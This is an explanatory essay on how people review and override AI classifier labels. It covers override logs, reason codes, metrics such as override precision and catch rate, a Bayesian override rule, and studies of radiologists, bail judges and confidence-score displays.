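# Designing the screen on which people override AI classifications: what reviewers need to see, and whether they should have to give a reason

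## What a reviewer does when an AI system has labelled a case

An AI system classifies a case by giving it a label, such as "threat" or "not a threat" for a post, or "abnormal" for a scan. A person then accepts the label or replaces it. Organisations use human review because models are fast but make mistakes, which they hope people will catch. How many mistakes people catch depends partly on the screen they use.

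People review AI classifications in quite different settings. On social platforms, a classifier flags posts as threats, and a moderator decides what stays up. In lending, a scoring model ranks applicants by risk, and an underwriter (the employee who decides on the loan) can approve an applicant whose score is too low or reject one whose score is high enough. In hospitals, software raises an alert while a doctor is prescribing, and the doctor changes the order or dismisses the alert. In British immigration enforcement, Home Office staff accept or reject recommendations from a tool named Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC).

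Some of these systems follow fixed rules that people wrote, whereas a trained AI classifier learns from examples. Many medical alerts are rule-based, and the Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that IPIC is part of its "Business Rules programme". The review step looks much the same for both kinds of system, but the errors may differ. A badly written rule tends to fail in the same way each time, so reviewers can learn when to ignore it, while a trained model's mistakes are usually harder to anticipate.

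### From score to log

Suppose someone posts, "I will kill you if you eat my leftovers again." A classifier gives the post a score of 0.83, meant as the probability that it is a threat. This is higher than the organisation's chosen threshold of 0.70, so the post gets the label "threat". The screen can show the label with a confidence score, here 83%, which is meant as the probability that the label is right.

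The organisation chooses the threshold. Lenders have long set such thresholds, and FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from a US bank regulator's examination manual with text dating from 2007, describes how. The bank sets a cut-off score, refuses credit below it and grants credit at or above it. To pick the cut-off, managers weigh the revenue from approving more people against the cost of the extra bad loans. A moderation team similarly weighs harmless posts taken down against threats left up.

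A score of 0.83 should be read as a probability only if the system's scores are calibrated, meaning that among cases scored 80%, the label is right about 80% of the time. The FDIC cautions that most credit scores, by themselves, only rank people by risk. In its example, 1 in 20 borrowers with a certain score are expected to turn out bad according to a credit bureau's chart, but the bank finds 5 in 20. The scores may still rank borrowers correctly, but the chart's figure is too low by a factor of five as a probability for that bank's borrowers.

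Next the post enters a queue. Some organisations send every label to a person, while others send only the doubtful ones. The FDIC, for example, describes banks that use "cut-off bands", ranges of scores for which a person takes an additional look. Which labels people review affects every later measurement, because a queue of borderline cases will normally contain a larger share of wrong labels than the system's output as a whole, and a label that no person reviews is never counted.

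Then the reviewer opens the screen. Medicine has a published standard for a fairly minimal one. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, from a body that writes standards for exchanging health data, specifies how decision-support software passes a "card" to a patient-record system. The card must have a one-sentence summary of under 140 characters, a level of urgency and the source of the guidance. It may also carry further detail, suggested actions and a list of reasons for overriding. A screen for an AI classifier can hold a good deal more:

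- the confidence score and the next most probable labels;
- a feature attribution, which lists the inputs that pushed the score up or down, with the size of each push;
- a written explanation of the label;
- source evidence, meaning the original material on which a person can check the label, such as the full post, document or image.

Suppose the reviewer opens the thread around the leftovers post and finds two flatmates who have been joking all afternoon. If the model scored only the post, the thread is private evidence, meaning information about the case that the reviewer has and the model did not use. She overrides the model by changing "threat" to "not a threat". The FDIC similarly describes lending overrides as managers bringing in information that the scoring system did not use. It advises considerable caution when the system predicts losses well, because a bank that overrides constantly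 might as well have no cut-off. A reviewer may also override a label without private evidence, because she interprets the same words differently.

The last step is logging the response. In the HL7 format, each entry identifies the card and records the outcome ("accepted" or "overridden") and the time. An override can also include a reason, either a code from the list or a free-text comment, but an acceptance has no field for one. HL7's *CDSHooksFeedback*, a newer draft of the format, keeps the same two outcomes. If the doctor ignores the card, the record system sends nothing, so an override rate computed from these entries leaves out ignored cards. The US health-research agency AHRQ (2024) sees a growing need to analyse such responses, including whether and why people override a recommendation.

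### Two things called a "reason code"

Anyone who reads about overrides in lending soon meets the phrase "reason code" in two senses that have little to do with each other.

In one sense, a reason code explains the score it accompanies. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* gives the example of someone new to credit whose score comes with code 14, "length of time accounts have been established". CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer-finance regulator's commentary on what lenders must tell rejected applicants, describes one way to find such reasons. For each factor in the scoring system, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average among people who only just passed. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. They must be factors the system actually scored, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness. The resulting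 list is close to a feature attribution cut down to a few entries.

Reason codes can also come from a person. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, a guide from the company behind the best-known US credit score, recommends that every override carry an "override reason code" so that the bank can evaluate its underwriters' decisions. The reviewer picks this code from a fixed list to say why they replaced the label. Unlike the model's own codes, which come only from its inputs, an override reason code can refer to something the model never had, such as a document that arrived after scoring.

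A scoring system and a loan officer can both play a part in one credit decision. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer turns her down, the reasons she receives must come from the officer's assessment under the CFPB commentary, even if the scoring system used some of the same factors. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both. A bank with only the model's codes on file could not properly explain either refusal.

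### Four outcomes

A reviewer can be right or wrong to accept a label, and right or wrong to override it. In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 posts "threat", and 800 of the labels are right. Reviewers look at all 1,000 posts and override 150 of the labels. They are right to override 110 of them and wrong to override the other 40, because those posts really were threats.

| | Label was right | Label was wrong | Total |
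|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 760 (right acceptance) | 90 (wrong acceptance) | 850 |
| Reviewer overrides | 40 (wrong override) | 110 (right override) | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call accepting a wrong label overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. They report that overreliance is the most frequent error in experiments on people working with AI. The invented reviewers fit that pattern, with 90 cases of overreliance and 40 of underreliance.

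Other researchers apply the same words to totals. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as accepting a larger share of labels than the system gets right. By that standard these reviewers over-rely as a group, since they accept 85% of the labels and only 80% are right. That description is accurate, but it leaves out the 40 real threats they let through. The single-case sense is more useful for judging a screen, because a change to the screen can reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

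Four measures follow from the table:

- The override rate is the share of reviewed labels that reviewers replace: 150 of 1,000, or 15%.
- Override precision is the share of overrides in which the reviewer was right and the AI wrong: 110 of 150, or 73%.
- The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong labels that reviewers replace: 110 of 200, or 55%.
- Final accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right after review: 760 right acceptances plus 110 right overrides, so 870 of 1,000, or 87%.

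Without review, accuracy would have been 80%. Review raised it by seven points, which is the 110 right overrides minus the 40 wrong ones, divided by 1,000. This subtraction works because there are only two labels. With five categories, a reviewer could correctly reject the AI's label and still choose another wrong one.

Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, which a platform may not want. Before review, all 200 mistakes were harmless posts labelled as threats. After review, 90 of those remain, and there are 40 new mistakes, which are real threats that reviewers cleared. If one missed threat does as much harm as three harmless posts wrongly removed, review has made things slightly worse, because the weighted total rises from 200 to 210 (90 + 3 × 40). These figures also leave out threats that the classifier missed, because the queue contained only posts it had labelled as threats.

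### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate is the easiest of the four measures to get, since it only requires counting log entries, but it is nearly useless on its own. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the range of final accuracy that is possible for any given AI accuracy and share of accepted labels. If a system is right 80% of the time and reviewers override 15% of its labels, their formulas give a final accuracy anywhere from 65% to 95%.

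| 150 overrides out of 1,000 labels | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Override precision | Catch rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every override right | 150 | 0 | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| The reviewers above | 110 | 40 | 73% | 55% | 87% |
| Reviewers who cannot tell right labels from wrong | 30 | 120 | 20% | 15% | 71% |
| Every override wrong | 0 | 150 | 0% | 0% | 65% |

In the third row, reviewers override at random, so they override right and wrong labels in proportion to how common each is. Because four labels in five are right, four overrides in five are mistakes on average, and accuracy falls nine points below that of the AI alone. A manager who saw only that 15% of labels were overridden could not tell this team from the one that raised accuracy to 87%.

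Very high override rates are an exception, because reviewers who replace more than 40% of these labels cannot be more accurate than the unaided system, however good they are. Only 200 of the labels are wrong, so past 400 overrides, mistaken overrides must outnumber correct ones.

Final accuracy has a similar weakness. Reviewers could reach 87% with 70 overrides, all of them correct, while catching only 35% of the AI's errors. They could also reach it with 330 overrides that fix all 200 errors but change 130 correct labels. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical explanations that would look equally good in a trial that reported only accuracy, because each raises it from 50% to 60%. The first leads people to override more often and more skilfully, while the second leads them to accept almost everything from a system that is right 70% of the time, and their few overrides are all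 mistakes.

All the measures except the override rate require someone to find out which labels were right, which can be difficult. In lending, FICO distinguishes low-side overrides, where an underwriter approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, from high-side overrides, where the underwriter declines one who scored above it. The bank can track how the first group repays, but the second group never got a loan. FICO suggests that a bank with many high-side overrides consider approving a small portion of those applicants to see how they repay. For a post, usually no later event shows whether the label was right, so somebody has to reread a sample more carefully. The sample needs to include accepted labels, because an organisation that rechecks only its overrides can compute override precision but can't tell how many errors its reviewers missed.

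### What to show and what to ask for

Two decisions about the screen bear on these numbers. The first is what to show the reviewer. Some elements help her tell the 200 wrong labels from the 800 right ones, while others only make her more likely to agree, or to disagree, whether or not the label is right.

The other design choice is what to ask reviewers for. Some screens don't let them proceed without giving a reason, either as a code or in free text. Often the reason is required only for overrides. Privacy International, a campaign group that objects to IPIC, reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. This requirement might make people reconsider and drop their weak overrides. If it removed exactly the 40 wrong ones in the example, final accuracy would rise from 87% to 91%. But it might also be a nuisance that discourages good and bad overrides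 alike. If it removed half of each kind, leaving 55 right and 20 wrong, accuracy would fall to 83.5% and the catch rate would drop from 55% to 27.5%, while override precision would stay at 73%.

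## When an override improves the decision

The hypothetical reviewers in the previous section overrode 150 labels, 110 of them correctly, but they could not know at the time which overrides were correct. A reviewer has to act on probabilities, so some of her overrides will be wrong even if she judges every case as well as anyone could.

### The override rule

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 posts "threat", each with a confidence score of 80%. The scores are calibrated, so 800 of the posts are threats and 200 are not. Some posts quote a song lyric that the reviewer recognises but the model did not. These include 5% of the real threats (40 posts) and 40% of the harmless posts (80 posts).

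The likelihood ratio, LR, is how common a piece of evidence is when the label is right, divided by how common it is when the label is wrong. For the lyric it is 5/40, or 1/8, and a ratio below 1 counts against the label. Let p be the probability that the label is right before the reviewer adds anything, here 0.8, and q the probability after she has taken the lyric into account. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by LR:

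q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × LR = 4 × 1/8 = 1/2

Odds of 1/2 mean that q is 1/3. Counting gives the same answer, since 40 of the 120 posts that quote a lyric are threats.

Whether she should override also depends on what each mistake costs. Let Lw be the loss from leaving a wrong label in place, Lo the loss from overturning a right one, and k what overriding costs the reviewer herself in effort and blame. Her expected loss is (1 − q) × Lw if she accepts the label and q × Lo + k if she overrides it. Overriding is therefore the better choice when

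q < (Lw − k) / (Lw + Lo)

If the two mistakes are equally bad and k is zero, the threshold is 1/2, and she should override. Overriding all 120 lyric posts corrects 80 labels and makes 40 correct ones wrong, which raises accuracy from 80% to 84% even though her override precision is only 67%. An auditor who later checked one of those 40 would find that she had cleared a real threat, although clearing it was sensible given what she knew.

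Now suppose that clearing a real threat does ten times as much harm as removing a harmless post. The threshold drops to 1/11, or about 9%, and she should keep the label even though it is probably wrong. To justify an override, her evidence would need a likelihood ratio below 1/40.

The threshold also drops as k rises, and requiring a reason can raise k. With equal losses of 1 and a k of 0.4, the threshold is 0.3, so a reviewer acting in her own interest would leave the lyric posts labelled as threats.

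The rule is useful mainly as a benchmark for real reviewers' decisions. It is of little use as an instruction, because moderators don't calculate likelihood ratios in their heads.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood ratio has to come from posts with the same score. Suppose the model had already used the lyric to lower its score from about 97% (odds of 32 to 1) to the 80% on the screen. A reviewer who multiplies the odds by 1/8 again gets a probability of 1/3 and overrides the label, but the label is still right 80% of the time, so four in five of these overrides would be mistakes. The correct likelihood ratio for evidence that the score fully reflects is 1.

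Double counting can also make reviewers accept too many labels. Suppose the model missed the lyric and gave the label a probability of 80%, or odds of 4, largely because the post contains the word "kill". The reviewer sees the same word and counts it as further evidence for the label, with a likelihood ratio of 4. The lyric has a likelihood ratio of 1/8, so she gets odds of 4 × 4 × 1/8 = 2, or 67%, and accepts the label. If she had not counted the word again, she would have got odds of 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, or 33%.

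In practice, the reviewer's evidence usually overlaps partly with the model's, because both have read the same words, and the extent of the overlap is hard to judge. Reviewers can more safely give full weight to information the model never received, such as the rest of the thread, though even this can partly repeat what the post already made clear.

### Radiologists with an AI's prediction

Professionals make this mistake too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was an image classifier that gave a probability for each disease. It used only the X-ray, and the radiologists knew this. Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured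 accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history did make them more accurate, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the panel's verdict by 4%. The radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they failed to combine it properly with the AI's predictions.

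The flat average hides gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and got worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. An ideal reasoner with correct beliefs cannot, on average, do worse for having more information, so Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists went wrong:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × log LR of the AI's prediction + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

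Someone who combined the AI's prediction with their own reading correctly would give each a weight of 1 (b = d = 1). In the version that fits best, the weight on the AI's prediction (b) is 0.26 and the weight on the radiologist's own reading (d) is 0.88, so radiologists give the AI's prediction far too little weight relative to their own reading. If a radiologist's own estimate is 50% and the AI's prediction should multiply her odds by 8, she should move to 89%, but with a b of 0.26 she moves only to about 63%.

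In the best-fitting version, radiologists also treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. This can lead them to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a 30% probability of a rare disease. That would be worrying on its own, but a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow might expect a higher figure from a system looking at the same shadow, so 30% should reassure her a little. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them. The researchers estimate that treating the prediction as independent led to adjustments in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists' estimates further from the panel's.

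So the same people can give an AI too little weight and also double count its evidence. Telling them to trust it more would address the underweighting, but it might make them move further when they update in the wrong direction.

The losses in the override rule can also be estimated from the experiment. Based on the radiologists' choices about follow-up, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the median radiologist treats a false alarm as half as bad as a missed disease. The two labels therefore need different cut-offs. If k is zero, a reviewer should override "disease present" only when its probability of being right is below 1/3, but should override "disease absent" whenever its probability of being right is below 2/3.

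Based on how the radiologists actually behaved, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. This result applies to AI classifiers more directly than most results in this field because the system studied was an AI classifier. But the radiologists entered probabilities and follow-up decisions instead of accepting or overriding a label, and they would have less to add to a system that also read the clinical history.

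### Which judges beat the algorithm

Bail judges also have information that the algorithm does not use, but most of them seem to use it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm used a fairly simple points system, based on factors such as age and prior convictions, to recommend releasing or detaining each defendant until trial. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

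These overrides are hard to grade because a judge may release someone against the recommendation either because she thinks he is a low risk (a different q in the override rule) or because she minds needless detention more than the algorithm's designers do (different losses). Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, which leaves only differences in predicting risk.

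The other difficulty is that nobody can see how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, just as lenders cannot see whether a declined applicant would have repaid. The researchers relied on the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges. When a judge releases almost everyone in a given range of scores, those defendants' behavior shows roughly how risky the group is. The researchers fitted a line across all the judges to estimate the risk of releasing the whole group.

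On these estimates, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. At their existing release rates, misconduct (missing court or a new arrest) was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, a 15% increase. About 69% of judges did worse than releasing the same share of defendants at random, though that figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released.

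The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the worse judges did and treated the facts in the score in much the same way. Years of experience did not predict skill, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they use private evidence. The weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts misconduct particularly well, and more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which do predict it. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing in which a different defendant, out on bail, was accused of a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more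 importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

The consequences of overriding may matter for judges as well. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions.

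The 90% figure should not be applied to content moderation or fraud review, because these judges were predicting future behaviour, generally before the hearing and from a written report. The evidence they had and the model lacked was mostly a few extra details in that report. A moderator can often check whether a post was a joke by opening the full thread, which is much stronger evidence than an out-of-state address. In moderation and fraud review too, though, having information the model lacks probably doesn't guarantee a better decision.

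### Too many overrides, or the wrong ones

The weaker judges already overrode the AI as often as the better ones, so their override rate does not explain why they did worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate how often people override from how well they choose when to. The method requires each person's own answer from before they saw the AI's. Their reliance level is how often they went with the AI when the two answers differed.

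In an invented set of 100 cases where an AI and a reviewer disagree over a two-way label, the AI is right in 60 and the reviewer's first answer is right in 40. An ideal reviewer could use the evidence to sort the cases into two groups of 50, with the AI right 45 times in the first and 15 times in the second. The actual reviewer follows the AI 70 times, 40 in the first group and 30 in the second.

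| Way of deciding | Times the AI is followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Best choice in every case | 50 | 80 |
| Best choice, but following the AI 70 times | 70 | 72 |
| Actual reviewer | 70 | 60 |

Combining the two could add at most 20 right decisions, from 60 to 80, but the actual reviewer adds none. She loses 8 by following the AI too often (80 minus 72), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses the other 12 by following it in the wrong cases (72 minus 60), which they call discrimination loss. Their formulas divide each loss by the possible gain of 20, giving 40% and 60%.

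A screen that only changes how willing she is to override can recover at most the 8. To recover the 12, it has to help her tell the cases apart.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the US law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came instead from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

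In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgements would barely have improved on the AI alone, whatever the screen showed. In a third experiment, people predicting re-arrest did better when they gave probabilities than when they gave yes-or-no answers, so some of the loss may arise when people turn a reasonable estimate into a decision.

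The method's weak point is its estimate of how well an ideal reviewer would perform. Guo and colleagues base this estimate on the same data they are analysing, which can overstate what anyone could have achieved and so inflate the losses. They report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate.

### When pairs beat the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The shortfall was 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does.

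Where people alone outperformed the AI alone, the two together did better than either, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was stronger, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in both. People classifying birds went from 81% accuracy alone to 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews went from 55% to 69%, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion. In the terms of the last example, they would have a lower discrimination loss.

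This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis does not test it. Nor does it compare experiments by whether reviewers had evidence the model never received, so we can infer little from its average about reviewers who do. Results also varied greatly between experiments, the tasks may not resemble real workplaces, and the AI systems are now old. As models improve, the AI is probably stronger than the person on more tasks, and on such tasks giving a person the final say tends to lower accuracy.

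In these experiments, neither showing the AI's confidence nor adding an explanation made a significant difference on average. The experiments mixed many kinds of confidence display and explanation, so a good version of either could still help in the right task. More recent results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, mostly from 2023 to 2025, that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. It counted positive effects of design changes in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. The studies measured success in different ways, and 20 of the 22 tested novices.

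## Showing confidence scores and alternative labels

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found no significant average benefit from showing people how confident the AI was. The override rule starts from p, the probability that the label is right, which a reviewer must guess if no score is shown. But a displayed score may be wrong, and people can misuse a correct one.

### Where the score comes from

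Suppose a moderation system chooses among four labels: threat, harassment, quotation and other. Someone posts "You're finished, I'm coming for you", which could be a threat or a line from a film. A conventional classifier first gives each label a raw score, say 2.4, 1.8, 0.7 and 0. A function called softmax then turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

score for a label = exp(its raw score) / sum of exp(raw score) over all labels

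The results are 0.55 for threat, 0.30 for harassment, 0.10 for quotation and 0.05 for other. The system picks "threat", and the screen can show 55% as the confidence score.

Softmax scores look like probabilities, but softmax doesn't ensure that they match how often the predictions are correct. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that modern neural networks do not produce calibrated softmax scores by themselves.

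A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can also label posts. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the prompt tells it to answer with a single label, the probability of the token "threat" can serve as the score. This works poorly if the model writes out its reasoning first, because once it has argued that the post is a threat, it gives "threat" a very high probability even if the argument was bad.

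The organisation can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates that figure like any other text, so it may not match how often answers with that score are right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* that some language models give wrong answers with high confidence.

Another option is to ask the model the same question 20 times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and count the answers. If 17 of them are "threat", the score is 85%. This takes about 20 times as much compute, and it measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100%.

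### Measuring calibration

Whatever the source of the scores, the organisation can check them against cases whose right label it knows. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts cases into groups with similar scores, finds the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |accuracy − average score|

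Here is an invented check on 1,000 labels, 800 of them right:

| Scores in the group | Cases | Average score | Right labels | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 450 | 90% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 240 | 80% | 0 points |
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 110 | 55% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.5 percentage points. Engineers can often reduce it by fitting a correction on cases with known answers, so that a raw score of 95% appears on the screen as 90%.

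Scores can have a low ECE and still not help reviewers find errors. If a system gave all 1,000 labels a score of 80% and 800 were correct, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help anyone find the 200 wrong labels. The ECE can also be low when scores are too high for posts in one dialect and too low for posts in another, because the errors can cancel out when the two groups are measured together.

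### A number, a band or nothing

The screen can show the score as a number, as a band such as "medium confidence", or not at all. A band avoids suggesting more precision than the system has, since a difference between 83% and 84% means little when the scores have an expected calibration error of 3.5 points. But a wide band can hide differences that should change the decision.

Suppose the "medium" band runs from 70% to 90%, and a reviewer has evidence the AI lacked, which is four times as likely if the label is wrong as if it is right. With this evidence, the probability that the label is right falls to 38% if the score was 71%, and to 67% if it was 89%. If keeping a wrong label is as bad as overriding a right one, and overriding has no other downside, she should override the first label and keep the second, but the screen shows "medium" for both.

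If the screen shows no confidence information, the reviewer has to treat every label as about equally reliable, unless she can see for herself which cases are hard. The experiments below mostly showed confidence as a number or a point on a scale, so they provide little evidence about confidence bands.

### Following the score without deciding better

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test of calibrated scores. In the study, 72 online workers predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant answered first, then received information from an AI and chose whether to keep their own answer or use the AI's. Some saw a score in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

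People who saw the AI's confidence scores switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, as they should. Those who didn't see the scores switched about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. But seeing the scores did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate.

The researchers suggest that the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. When the AI's confidence was high, most people already agreed with it, so there was little to gain from switching to its answer. When its confidence was low, people's answers were no better than the AI's. A low score can give a reviewer reason to doubt the label, but she still needs a way to find a better one.

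Evidence that the AI lacks might help reviewers. Half the participants knew the marital status of the person being classified and knew that the AI did not, but this made no significant difference to their final accuracy. The test was weak, because leaving out marital status lowered the AI's own accuracy only from 84% to 83%. Each combination of conditions also had just nine participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

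### When the score is too high or too low

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, who had checked that their scores were calibrated, Li and colleagues deliberately showed some people miscalibrated scores. Their 126 participants guessed which city a photograph came from, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

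| Average score shown | AI's accuracy | Adoption rate | Gain in accuracy from AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 7.2 points |

People took the percentages at face value. They rejected more good advice when the scores were too low and adopted more bad advice when the scores were too high. In both cases, a ten-point error reduced the benefit they got from the AI by well over a third. Only 29% of the people who saw the low scores and 26% of those who saw the high ones noticed anything wrong.

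In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their answers during practice. About three quarters then recognised the problem. They followed less of the overconfident AI's bad advice, but they also came to distrust its predictions in general and rejected more of its good advice. Their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

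So it is probably better to correct the scores before showing them than to show wrong scores with a warning. But the participants were guessing cities with an unfamiliar AI, and moderators who use one system for months may learn how its scores tend to be wrong.

### The reviewer's own confidence

A reviewer's confidence in her own judgement also affects whether she overrides. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 study, people who were more confident beforehand were less likely to adopt an AI answer that contradicted theirs. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%, so a 50% chance of switching would fall to about 37%. Participants had heard that the AI was about 76% accurate, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time.

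An AI's confidence score can change how confident reviewers feel, when ideally their confidence would reflect how much they know about the case. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI that showed its confidence, and 40 alone again. While they worked with the AI, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and it stayed there afterwards. This shift affected how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and it was smaller among people who were told immediately whether each answer was right.

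A reviewer's confidence may partly reflect the AI's, which is a problem for any rule that gives the decision to whichever of the two is more confident. Feedback weakened this effect, but many real reviewers, including most moderators, don't get that feedback.

An AI label can raise people's confidence even if the screen shows no confidence score. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge the political leaning of news articles before and after seeing a language model's label and explanation. People became more confident whether or not the label matched the publisher's usual leaning. A mismatch does not prove that the model was wrong, because political leaning is a matter of interpretation.

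### Confident accusations

People do not always agree more with an AI when its confidence score is higher. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether written statements about accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. A fictitious AI gave its verdict on a slider from "certainly a lie" to "certainly true", and participants answered on an identical slider. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate. The analysis covered 373 people.

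When the AI labelled a statement a lie, people rated it on average 19 points closer to "truthful" on the 100-point scale than the AI did. When the AI labelled it true, their ratings differed by only 5 points in the other direction. The gap between their ratings and the AI's grew as the AI's confidence rose, especially for statements it had labelled lies.

Some of this may come from the slider itself. Someone who ignored the AI and left every answer in the middle would be about 5 points away from a hesitant verdict and 45 points away from a very confident one. But the slider cannot explain everything, because the deviation grew with confidence for accusations and hardly changed for verdicts of "true".

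Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies and are reluctant to accuse anyone falsely. That reluctance is a poor reason to reject a strong accusation, though it can justify rejecting a weak one. If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a missed lie, a reviewer following the override rule should reject any accusation that is less than 80% likely to be right. An accusation with a calibrated score of 95% should stand unless the reviewer has good evidence against it.

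In this experiment, rejecting the accurate AI's verdicts made people's judgments less accurate. The researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen true statement would be rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. That chance was 90% for the accurate AI alone, but 76% for people who saw its verdicts. With the weak AI, it was 57% for people and 54% for the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

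"Threat" and "fraud" are accusations too, so moderators and fraud reviewers might also resist the labels that deserve the most trust. The experiment is weak evidence that they do, because it measured distances on a slider rather than overrides, and participants earned nothing for being right. It also assigned the AI's confidence at random, so high-confidence verdicts were no more reliable than low-confidence ones. A Google DeepMind fact-checking study also varied the AI's confidence, and is discussed below with source evidence.

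### Runner-up labels and ranked lists

A reviewer who sees "threat, 55%" knows that the label may well be wrong, but not what else the post might be. The simplest addition is the second most probable label, here "harassment, 30%". A ranked list shows a fixed number of the most probable labels, such as the top three, usually with their scores.

A list of alternative labels can make overriding easier, because the reviewer can click on one instead of searching through a long menu. This lowers k in the override rule, the burden that overriding places on the reviewer herself. The list may also keep her from considering labels that are not on it.

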